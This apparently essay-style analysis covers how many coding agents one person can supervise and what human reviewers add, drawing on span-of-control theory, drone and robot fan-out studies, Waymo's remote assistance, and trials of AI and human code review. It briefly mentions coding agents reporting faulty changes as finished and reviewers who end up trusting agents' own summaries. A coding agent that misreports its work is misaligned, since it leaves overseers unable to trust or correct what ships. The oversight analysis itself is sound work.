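A short phase is plausible because the agents have improved so quickly. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. The figure rose to about an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. In chess, centaurs went from clearly ahead of engines alone to level with them over roughly a decade.

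Developers who answered Amodei on Slashdot described different experiences. One was still correcting a Claude model every five minutes, while another had translated whole programs from Python to Go in an evening. A third asked why Anthropic had not replaced its own engineers. These are anecdotes about models that have since been surpassed, but they fit OpenAI's finding that success rates vary widely between types of work. Software probably won't leave the centaur phase all at once, because an agent may no longer need a human partner for one task while still being barely useful to one on another.

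In *Software's Centaur Era*, Marmorstein (2026) denied in May that the phase had begun. The essay opens in an imagined 2030 in which AI has taken over all knowledge work. The narrator tells an agent to keep making money, then stops himself from suggesting a problem to work on, because any suggestion would lower the expected return. This test is much stricter than any used in chess, because it requires that the human have nothing to offer even in choosing the goal. Current agents are nowhere near passing it.

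But a centaur phase can begin long before that. It requires an agent that can do a whole piece of work, as a chess engine can play a whole game, and a person who can improve the result. An agent limited to four-minute tasks is closer to autocomplete. Agents that finish day-long tasks meet the first condition, and by November 2026 they usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks. People improve the result on some tasks and not others, but it has become hard to deny in general that the phase has begun.

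Blodgett (2026), a software engineer, writes in *The Reverse Centaur* that he enjoys tools such as Claude and Copilot when he is in charge and they do the tedious parts. But he takes seriously the writer Cory Doctorow's warning that companies fund such tools to create "reverse centaurs", people who serve a machine that makes the decisions. A correspondence player who only copies out engine moves is close to this. Blass thought the 33rd final might have a single win because somebody would miscopy a move. Such a player can lose a game by miscopying but can do nothing to win one. A reviewer who must approve changes at an agent's pace, with no power to refuse, is in much the same position.

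### Where software differs from chess

The rules of chess define winning, but in software somebody has to decide what the program should do, often from sparse instructions. One developer in the Slashdot thread said that working out what to build was most of the job, and that customers would hand over a program written in R and ask only for the same thing in Python. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Paul Ford making a similar point in September, that "truly cutting-edge software" still requires people to think and work together.

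This difference favours people, who can add to the product by choosing and explaining goals even when the agent writes better code. But it gives them a role only at the start of the work, and a company can have someone write careful instructions while nobody reads the result. The advantage may also be temporary. When Nickel proposed new scoring for drawn games in 2015, he expected human judgment to gain from the change, but also expected programmers to adapt the engines eventually.

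A chess game also ends in a clear result, and an engine can learn from huge numbers of games against itself. A program may pass its tests within minutes and still have a design that causes trouble when someone tries to extend it a year later. Developers of agents get less feedback about such faults, so experienced reviewers may stay better than agents at finding them for longer. The Lobanov game is the nearest chess equivalent, because the engine's first evaluation was wrong and the reason lay several moves away. But Edwards's advantage in such positions shrank within a few years as engines improved. Slow feedback also makes it easier to remove the reviewer, because a company that stops reviewing saves money immediately and discovers the damage later.

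Small, well-specified coding tasks have a ceiling like the one in chess. For example, the shop's export either includes the orders from the last day of the month or it doesn't. The benchmark SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and bug report and checks the fix against the project's own tests. When models score close to 100% on a benchmark, which Anthropic calls saturation, the scores show little about which person or model is better. A reviewer's contribution to work like this won't show up in the scores even if it still exists, just as a player's doesn't show up in the results of a correspondence final.

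A whole product has no such limit, since it can always be faster, safer or more useful. That leaves people more room to contribute, but it also makes a poor contribution more harmful. A correspondence player with nothing to add can follow the engine and draw, but if a reviewer with nothing to add holds up an agent for two days, the company loses two days of work that a rival without a reviewer would not lose.

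A blunder in chess loses at most one point and harms nobody outside the game. A faulty software release can lose customers' money or expose their medical records, so an independent check is worth more in software than chess scores can show. But much of the harm falls on customers, so a company that saves money by dropping the check may not pay for the damage.

Pal (2026), in *Deep Blue*, also points out that chess survives as a contest between humans, whereas most people treat software as a utility. In correspondence chess, an extreme case, entries for the preliminary round of the world championship rose by 23% in 2026, to 221 players, while the final had yet to produce a win. Those players take part because they like to, and nobody saves money by replacing them. The long survival of humans in correspondence chess is therefore very weak evidence that companies will keep paying people to review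 code.

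## How many agents one person can supervise

A company that keeps its reviewers can still cut the cost of review by assigning more agents to each one. In management, the number of subordinates one person can supervise is called the span of control. Armies have kept it small for centuries, but it depends mainly on how often a subordinate needs attention and how long each interruption takes. The same reviewer may be able to supervise forty coding agents under some conditions and be unable to keep up with even one under others.

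### Graicunas's count of relationships

A well-known argument for small spans comes from V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris. He published it in March 1933, according to Nickols (2012), in *Span of Control*, and Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted it in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. Graicunas pointed out that a supervisor has to keep track of relationships as well as individuals. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each man alone, with each in the other's presence, and with what each thinks of the other, which makes six relationships. With *n* subordinates there are:

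- *n* relationships with individuals
- *n*(*n* − 1) relationships between one subordinate and another, counting both directions
- *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1) relationships with a subordinate in the company of one or more colleagues

Graicunas calculated that a supervisor with *n* subordinates has *n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1) relationships to manage, which comes to 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five and 222 for six. He recommended a maximum of five subordinates, and preferably four, except for routine work.

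Graicunas's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish the limit. He assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 with groups, which are the numbers his formula gives for four subordinates. His evidence was military custom and the observation that most people can remember only about six digits after hearing them once. If each relationship is counted once instead of from both sides, five subordinates produce 41 relationships instead of 100. The formula also gives equal weight to every group, including groups that never meet.

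In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), the political scientist Herbert Simon attacked rules that limit how many people one manager should supervise. He argued that such administrative rules come in contradictory pairs, and that nothing in the theory shows which to follow. A narrow span gives each manager fewer people to watch but adds layers of management, and administrators also had a rule against too many layers. If each manager has four subordinates, 64 workers need 21 managers on three levels, but if each has eight, they need only nine managers on two levels.

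Data on real managers are hard to compare with Graicunas's limit, because different definitions of the span produce very different averages. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) argues that the limit does not apply at the bottom of an organisation, since workers there repeat the same operation and managers can check their work from output figures. Some companies now expect AI to widen spans further up. In a passage quoted in Surfing Complexity's *The coming coordination calamity*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had cut middle managers because AI lets each remaining manager have more direct reports. He gave no figures in that passage.

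Graicunas made an exception for subordinates whose work does not overlap. The general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. The same exception covers coding agents that fix unrelated bugs, but not agents that build parts of one feature, because two changes that work separately can fail together. Four such agents make six pairs to check, and ten make 45.

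### Managers who only answer questions

A manager whose staff work separately and come only with questions can have a much larger span. Suppose each worker takes on one problem an hour, solves a share *F* of them alone and brings the rest to the manager, who spends *h* hours on each question. A team of *n* workers brings *n*(1 − *F*) questions an hour, and answering them takes *n* × *h* × (1 − *F*) hours. The manager has only one hour in each hour to give, so the largest team is

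*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *F*))

If a question takes 15 minutes and workers solve 90% of problems alone, one manager can support 40 workers. Small gains in reliability matter most when reliability is already high. Raising *F*, the share of problems workers solve alone, from 50% to 55% increases the number of workers a manager can support by 11%, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles that number because workers ask half as many questions.

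The economist Luis Garicano introduced this model of the firm in 2000. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents that can do the workers' job or the manager's. All the agents have the same knowledge, so they solve the same share of problems. In the paper's plotted examples, answering a question takes half as long as working on a problem. One person could then support about 3.5 agents that each solve 42.5% of problems alone, or about 13 that each solve 85%.

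In this model, AI can shrink some managers' spans while widening others. When the agents are about as knowledgeable as ordinary workers, the most knowledgeable managers switch to supervising them. Their spans shrink because the agents are less knowledgeable than their former staff and need help more often. Managers who previously had the weakest workers get larger spans. When the agents are as knowledgeable as managers, everyone who remains a manager has a larger span than before.

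Ide and Talamàs also assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so people can help only some of the agents. The rest work alone, which is efficient in the model. But in the model an unsolved problem does no harm beyond the lost output, and a worker always knows when to ask for help. The model has no equivalent of a coding agent that reports a faulty change as finished, which is the main problem a reviewer is there to catch.

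*The Turing Valley* (2024) models another way the gain from supervision can disappear. If a person needs as long to handle a question as to do a whole piece of work, supervision changes which problems that person works on, but not how many. By the same logic, a reviewer who needs as long to check a change as to write it covers no more code than before.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models firms that choose how much their workers know. As automation of the workers' tasks increases, the best number of workers per manager for the firm first falls and then rises. If automation goes far enough and the AI makes few enough errors, the firm no longer needs a separate layer of managers, because every remaining worker can solve every problem.

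### One reviewer and several coding agents

Suppose a coding agent works without pause and finishes a change every 60 minutes, and a person needs 15 minutes to review each change. One person can keep up with four such agents. If the agent instead finishes a change every 10 minutes, it produces six changes an hour, but the reviewer can clear only four. One person cannot keep up with even one agent at that speed, and the backlog grows by two changes every hour.

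Now suppose only one change in ten needs a person. The 60-minute agent then creates 1.5 minutes of review an hour, and the reviewer can cover 40 agents. With 10-minute agents the figure is 6.7. In general, if an agent takes *T* minutes per change, a review takes *R* minutes, and a share *q* of changes needs review, the span is

*N* = *T* / (*qR*)

Research on robots gives a slightly different answer. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of machines one operator can keep working at once. If a machine can run unattended for a time *NT* and needs attention for a time *IT*, then

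fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

For the 60-minute agent this gives five instead of four, because the formula assumes that a machine waits while the operator attends to it. Each agent works for 60 minutes and then waits through a 15-minute review, so its cycle takes 75 minutes, enough time for five reviews. At any moment one agent is under review and the other four are working. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) uses a similar rule for a fleet of robot arms and also adds one, because the operator is always controlling one of the arms.

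| | 60 minutes per change | 10 minutes per change |
|---|---|---|
| Every change reviewed, agent keeps working | 4 | 0.67 |
| Every change reviewed, agent waits | 5 | 1.67 |
| One change in ten reviewed, agent keeps working | 40 | 6.7 |
| One change in ten reviewed, agent waits | 41 | 7.7 |

Four agents that never stop produce four changes an hour. Adding a fifth does not increase output, because the reviewer can handle only four changes an hour, so each of the five agents delivers one every 75 minutes. Faster agents do not raise this limit. Ide and Talamàs measure AI agents in units of human working time, so an agent that works six times as fast would count as six agents.

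When a person reviews every change, the number of agents they can supervise falls as agents speed up. The reviewer still gets through four changes an hour, so the company can use the agents' extra speed only by hiring more reviewers or leaving some of the code unread. Under review by exception, the number of agents one person can supervise rises as agents become more reliable, but it still falls as they get faster. If agents become six times as fast, the share of changes that need a person must fall from 10% to about 1.7% for one person to keep supervising 40 agents.

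### What happened when people supervised several robots

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze for ten targets. The first participants worked alone for a fixed payment, and some made little effort, so the researchers switched to races between groups of eight people with cash prizes. Each player had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number in motion. Some robots stopped at the first obstacle, some bounced off and kept trying, and some planned a path around the obstacles they could sense.

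| Robot | Maze with 35% obstacles | Maze with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Better robots and easier mazes raised the fan-out, but higher speed lowered it. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut their fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so a player could not keep even one moving all the time. The faster robot was as good at its job but reached the next obstacle sooner, much as the 10-minute agent reaches its next review sooner.

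Olsen and Wood at first measured how long a robot ran before it got stuck, but they found that players left robots alone for much less time than that. Players saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or set short goals because they did not trust the robot with longer ones. An estimate of how long a coding agent can work alone may therefore overstate how long a careful supervisor will leave it alone. The calculated effort per robot also rose by 25% to 46% on a smaller display that required scrolling, so some of the time spent on code review probably depends on how the tool presents the change.

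Other experiments give numbers in the same range. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for those that could not. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) had one person guide robots through 20 cluttered scenes, first one at a time and then in groups of four. Guiding four at once cut the maximum human time from 100 minutes to 25, but the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded slightly less often. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that found one operator can command eight to twelve robots. An operator can command more if one order goes to a whole group, which is possible only when the robots are doing much the same thing.

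### Waiting for a person to notice

Fan-out assumes that the operator turns to each machine as soon as it needs help. In Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a third quantity corrects for this. It is the time *WT* that a machine spends waiting because the operator is busy elsewhere or has not noticed the problem:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

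If each finished change waits 15 minutes before anyone looks at it, the 60-minute agent's fan-out falls from five to three.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Most were officers or trainee officers, and nine had flown aircraft. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. Each person used one of four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, the next drew it as a timeline, and a third also recommended changes. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is a form of review by exception.

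Once an operator turned to a drone, solving its problem took 81.5 seconds on average. A drone that had to queue behind another waited 35 seconds. But when the operator had not noticed that a drone needed help, the average delay was 264 seconds. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in their calculation for the harder session, the number of drones one person could control fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop was with the most automated version, whose users could leave arming and firing to the software but still had to change plans and routes themselves. The version that recommended schedule changes did particularly poorly because its users became absorbed in fixing conflicts predicted for later and neglected drones that needed them immediately.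 Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But lapses in attention caused most of the waiting, which a count of reviews per hour would not have shown.

Reviewers also need some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay within that limit, the reviewer in the worked example should have 28 agents instead of 40, or about three instead of four if every change needs review. Queues also grow quickly as a reviewer approaches full capacity. If changes arrive at random and each review takes exactly 15 minutes, the average wait for review to start is 17.5 minutes when the reviewer is busy 70% of the time and 67.5 minutes at 90%.

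Average workload can therefore overstate how available a supervisor is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help single robots needed while learning tasks such as handling a test tube. It estimates from this that one operator supervising ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. But nobody ran ten robots together, and the paper notes that its averages don't rule out many simultaneous alerts or long waits for a robot that needs help.

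Researchers still use the simple ratio as a starting point. *FleetScape* (2026) found that a drone needed its pilot about every 263 seconds, and that each manual intervention took about 38 seconds, including five to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones. The study also accounted for other kinds of interaction before testing fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

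### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo's driverless taxis are a large working example of review by exception. On 17 February 2026, the company had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time, or about one person for every 43 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Staff respond when a car requests information and do not watch the cars continuously. The car's driving system can accept or reject their advice.

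The ratio only approximates a span of control. Some of the 3,000 vehicles are presumably parked or charging at any moment, which would lower the number per person. But the 70 staff include the team that handles crashes, so fewer than 70 are answering ordinary requests. Waymo's cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour a staff member is on duty. Even if the staff were never idle, they would average less than two minutes per ride.

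Such a ratio works only because most rides need little or no help, and the cars' requests may not arrive evenly. A flooded street or a power cut could confuse dozens of cars at once, and it is hard to predict from an average of 43 cars per person how long the last one would wait. The mix of problems also changes. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and that the cars still met situations they had no script for. New cities may therefore raise the share of rides that need a person's help, even while the cars improve in the old ones.

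The people on duty may also be limited in what they can do. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based crash team could move a stopped vehicle, while other staff in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines give advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that US Senator Ed Markey has asked federal officials to investigate remote assistance across the industry and accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency". After questioning seven companies, his office argued that cars without a safety driver need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with one.

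### When the flags are wrong

A Waymo car has to detect that it needs help before a person can give it. Review by exception for code likewise depends on detecting which changes need review, and the formula for the span doesn't measure how accurately that is done. Suppose 40 agents produce 40 changes an hour, four of them faulty, and a program flags four for review. If it flags the four faulty ones, the reviewer sees every fault. If it flags three faulty changes and one sound one, the reviewer is just as busy and the span is still 40, but one faulty change an hour gets through unread.

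The miss rate could easily be much higher. If the flags in this example caught only a third of the faults, which is roughly the share of past bugs that Anthropic estimates its automated reviewer would catch, about 21 faulty changes would go out in an eight-hour day. Reading all 40 changes would take a person ten hours for every hour the agents ran, and experiments on monitoring show that the person would still miss some faults.

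The span also depends on how sensitive the company makes the program that flags changes for review. If the program flags 5% of changes instead of 10%, the reviewer's span doubles to 80 agents, whether the agents have improved or the program has become less sensitive. A company under pressure to cut the cost of review can therefore report a larger span without improving safety.

One remedy is for the reviewer to also read a random sample of the changes that the program did not flag. With a 5% sample, the reviewer reads 14.5% of all changes and can cover about 28 agents instead of 40. That is a substantial reduction of almost a third, but the reviewer can use the sample to estimate how many faults the flags are missing, provided they can recognise those faults.

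### How many agents developers run at once

Developers who describe their own work mostly report supervising only a few agents. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, puts his ceiling at three to four in a typical session. He also cites the developer Simon Willison, who said that running four left him worn out by 11 a.m. For a two-hour session with three agents, Osmani gives each one a task whose result he can review in half an hour. At that rate, he could keep up with at most four agents. Reviewing the work of three takes 90 minutes, or 75% of the session, which is slightly above the level at which the drone operators' performance began to suffer.

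How many agents Osmani can supervise depends on the work. He finds two agents on new architectural problems more tiring than four on well-defined migrations, in which code moves from one system to another. Vague instructions also bring him back to the same agent repeatedly. In the formula's terms, clear instructions lengthen the time an agent can run unattended. He also describes a constant worry, which the formula leaves out, that an agent he has not checked for 20 minutes is going wrong.

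People with a commercial interest in parallel agents give higher figures. Superset, which makes a tool for running them, says in *managing coding agents in parallel* that its staff reliably manage five to seven agents each, and it set a goal of 100 each by the end of 2026. It also says that most of its agents spend more time waiting for review than working. If an engineer with six agents reviews all day, each agent's full cycle takes as long as six reviews, and the agent works for less than half of that time. Its working time is then under three reviews, which gives a fan-out below four. Six agents at Superset would therefore produce less than four agents that never had to wait.

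Tunguz, a venture investor in technology companies, says he can barely manage four agents, while very productive engineers manage 10 to 15. He says these engineers write out all the tasks in detail, let the agents finish, and then review the results. They throw away half the work and redo it with better instructions, so 10 to 15 agents yield roughly five to seven usable results per round. This account of the engineers is second-hand and comes from an investor, but it shows why the number of running agents is a poor measure of output.

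None of these sources reports how long the agents ran between reviews, how long the reviews took and how many faults got through, so the figures cannot confirm the formula. They do fit its prediction for a person who reviews everything, if each review takes a quarter to a third as long as the agent's work. Superset accepts that reviewing everything won't scale and wants other agents to check the work first. People would then see a prepared summary and, for simple changes, click yes or no. A person reviewing 100 changes in an eight-hour day would have less than five minutes for each, even without breaks. At that pace, the reviewer would have to rely on the agents' account of their own work, which may leave out what an independent check is meant to find.

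Surfing Complexity points out that supervising several agents adds to the coordination engineers already do with colleagues. Managers with more direct reports may find that each of those people now runs a team of agents too. A person can therefore probably supervise fewer agents on an ordinary working day than in a session set aside for them.

Osmani describes a developer who goes past the limit. The developer starts the session well with two agents, adds a third and a fourth, and by noon is accepting output without reading it carefully. Osmani says this feels like productivity. Some people who report running many agents may have reached this point without noticing, so their numbers are better evidence of how many agents a person can start than of how many they can supervise.

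## Experiments on what a human adds to an AI's work

A person may add nothing to agents' work even if they can keep up with all the agents they supervise. To measure what the person adds, researchers have to score people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Many experiments don't test the AI alone, so they can't measure synergy, which is how much the team outperforms the better of its two members.

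### When teams beat their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated 2020 to mid-2023, that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. It combined tasks with different scoring systems using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% range of −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

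The sign of the effect depended on which partner was stronger and on the type of task.

| | Team compared with the better partner (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Human stronger alone | +0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 (not significantly above zero) |

The pattern is clear in one experiment from the collection, where the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI scored by itself. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the human made the final decision, as a code reviewer does.

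Code review belongs with the cases in which teams lost, because approving or rejecting a change is a choice between fixed options and agents now usually match or beat skilled people on well-specified coding tasks. Part of the measured loss may be an artefact, since picking the better partner after seeing the scores also picks the luckier one. This bias is largest when the partners perform about equally well, so it probably explains little of the −0.54.

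*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which left some hope that newer systems would do better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update of that analysis, gives this hope little support. The researchers used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI. Teams again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, they fell further short of the better of the two working alone than in the 2024 analysis (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models studied are probably well behind those of late 2026.

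Teams did better in the update when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it favours having people set requirements while agents write code over having both judge the same change. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data and found tentative evidence of higher synergy when people got feedback on how their decisions turned out. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also got feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. Code reviewers often get little feedback, because someone else may fix a missed fault months later.

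### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known early experiment in software is METR's randomised trial from the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers fixed the tasks in advance because AI can increase the number of lines of code or changes without increasing the work done.

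Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Since no agent worked alone, the trial measured augmentation in speed, not synergy. But these experienced developers misjudged whether the tool sped them up, so they may also misjudge how much their reviewing adds.

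The slowdown appears to have ended. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the original group (with a range from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new group (15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

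The main difficulty was finding people willing to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saved the most time. Developers who ran several agents also worked on other things while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

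### What people contributed to an agent's work

Comparing an agent alone with the same agent plus a person avoids having to find people who will work without AI. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) tested both conditions, as well as people alone. Its 45 participants, students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents, each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot's agent. The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 solved 0.67% of tasks by itself, people alone solved 18.9%, and people with the agent solved 31.1%, a synergy of about 12 percentage points over people alone. On the hardest tasks, people solved 6.7% alone and 23.3% with the agent.

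Luo and colleagues chose the tasks to produce this kind of result. They kept a task design only if the agent they used for screening solved at most 5% of its versions and each of the other leading models solved at most 10%. The experiment therefore shows that people can add a lot to work that agents fail at, but it doesn't show how common such work is. Luo and colleagues also expect later agents to solve some of the tasks without help.

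The tasks were hard for agents because the requirements were hidden in vague descriptions, diagrams, old, undocumented code and the rules of a particular business. People could work out these requirements and leave much of the coding to the agent. The agent also contributed ideas, and about half of the participants said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that it proposed.

Other studies found that people mainly contributed knowledge the agent lacked. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study complained that the AI lacked knowledge of their projects' unwritten conventions. In a separate preliminary test on some of the same projects, agents running alone often got the core of a task right but left out documentation and tests, or broke style rules. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes another study in which missing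 tacit knowledge was the main barrier to using an agent well.

Passing on that knowledge can take more effort than doing the work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a small industrial trial in which developers completed 3 of 12 tasks with an agent on the first day and 1 of 9 on the second. Without AI, they completed 9 of 12 and 5 of 9. By the second day, their main difficulty had shifted from the agent's errors to explaining the task to it. The most experienced robotics engineer completed no tasks with the agent that day. The trial was too small to support many conclusions about agents in general, but it shows that a person working with an agent can do worse than the same person working alone.

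### How many faults human reviewers catch

Human reviewers miss many faults even when they are looking for them. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. In the earlier formula, a reviewer who repairs a larger share of faulty changes (*c*) may also spoil more sound ones (*s*), so greater diligence doesn't necessarily improve the ratio of *c* to *s*.

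The usual advice on the size of a change comes from *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen, 2006), published by SmartBear, which sells review software. The book analysed about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer defects per thousand lines when changes were large or when they read quickly. Cohen recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, when people begin to tire. The study was observational, and nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so large changes may have had fewer per line. But if the advice is even roughly right, it limits how much agent-written code people can check. At 400 lines an hour, a 15-minute review covers 100 lines.

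### How AI reviewers compare

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which McAleese and colleagues trained models to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than people working unaided, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. A person working with a model reported fewer of these false bugs than the model did alone, so people were still useful for filtering out false alarms.

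Newer models are still far from reliable. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests in the SWE-bench benchmark, but 60 failed stricter ones. After rechecking every label, the researchers counted 55 changes as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could read the code and run their own tests.

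At its highest setting in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the correct ones. No other model or setting accepted fewer of the wrong ones. If one change in six is wrong, as the stricter tests suggest for Django, accepting only the changes Opus approves would raise the share of correct changes from 83% to 91%. At its lowest setting, Opus approved 18 changes without any recorded reasoning, and six of them were wrong.

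The true miss rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked. Shen's company makes a tool that runs AI reviews. No people reviewed the same changes, so the study can't show whether a human would have done better.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 56.5% of suggestions from human reviewers but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. Adoption is a rough guide to quality, since a busy developer may ignore a correct warning. More than 95% of the AI comments were about defects or code improvements, while human reviewers also asked about testing, checked their understanding and shared knowledge.

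### When the author and the reviewer share a model

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 16% of faults, but if they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing and 40% get through. A reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent was trained on the same data and may misread an instruction in the same way. The faults left in the code are also ones that the model failed to avoid or catch while writing it.

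Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence. Song also excluded one set of same-model reviews because its origin was uncertain.

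*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a reviewer's ability mattered more than its independence from the code's author. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed and rewrote its own solutions and the other's without running the code. The counts below are derived from the published results.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before | Faulty drafts repaired | Sound drafts spoiled | Correct after |
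|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 30% of the faulty ones and spoiled 12% of the sound ones. These rates are close to those of the hypothetical reviewer who made a 90% reliable agent's work worse. Although GPT-5.5 came from another developer, it repaired no more of Claude's faults than Claude did itself.

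Models from different developers may also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

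A person may therefore add more variety than another model. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) gives some support for this from a creative task. Groups that mixed people and AI averaged 87.8 on the main score, compared with 72.8 for groups that mixed two AI models and about 65 for groups with only one model. Code review differs from this task, and a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first may adopt its mistakes. Still, a human who catches a modest share of faults can be worth keeping if every model misses those faults.

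### Why people stop noticing

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining human part harder. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. But people cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they no longer use. When the machine fails, the operator has to take over an unusually difficult case with less practice than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

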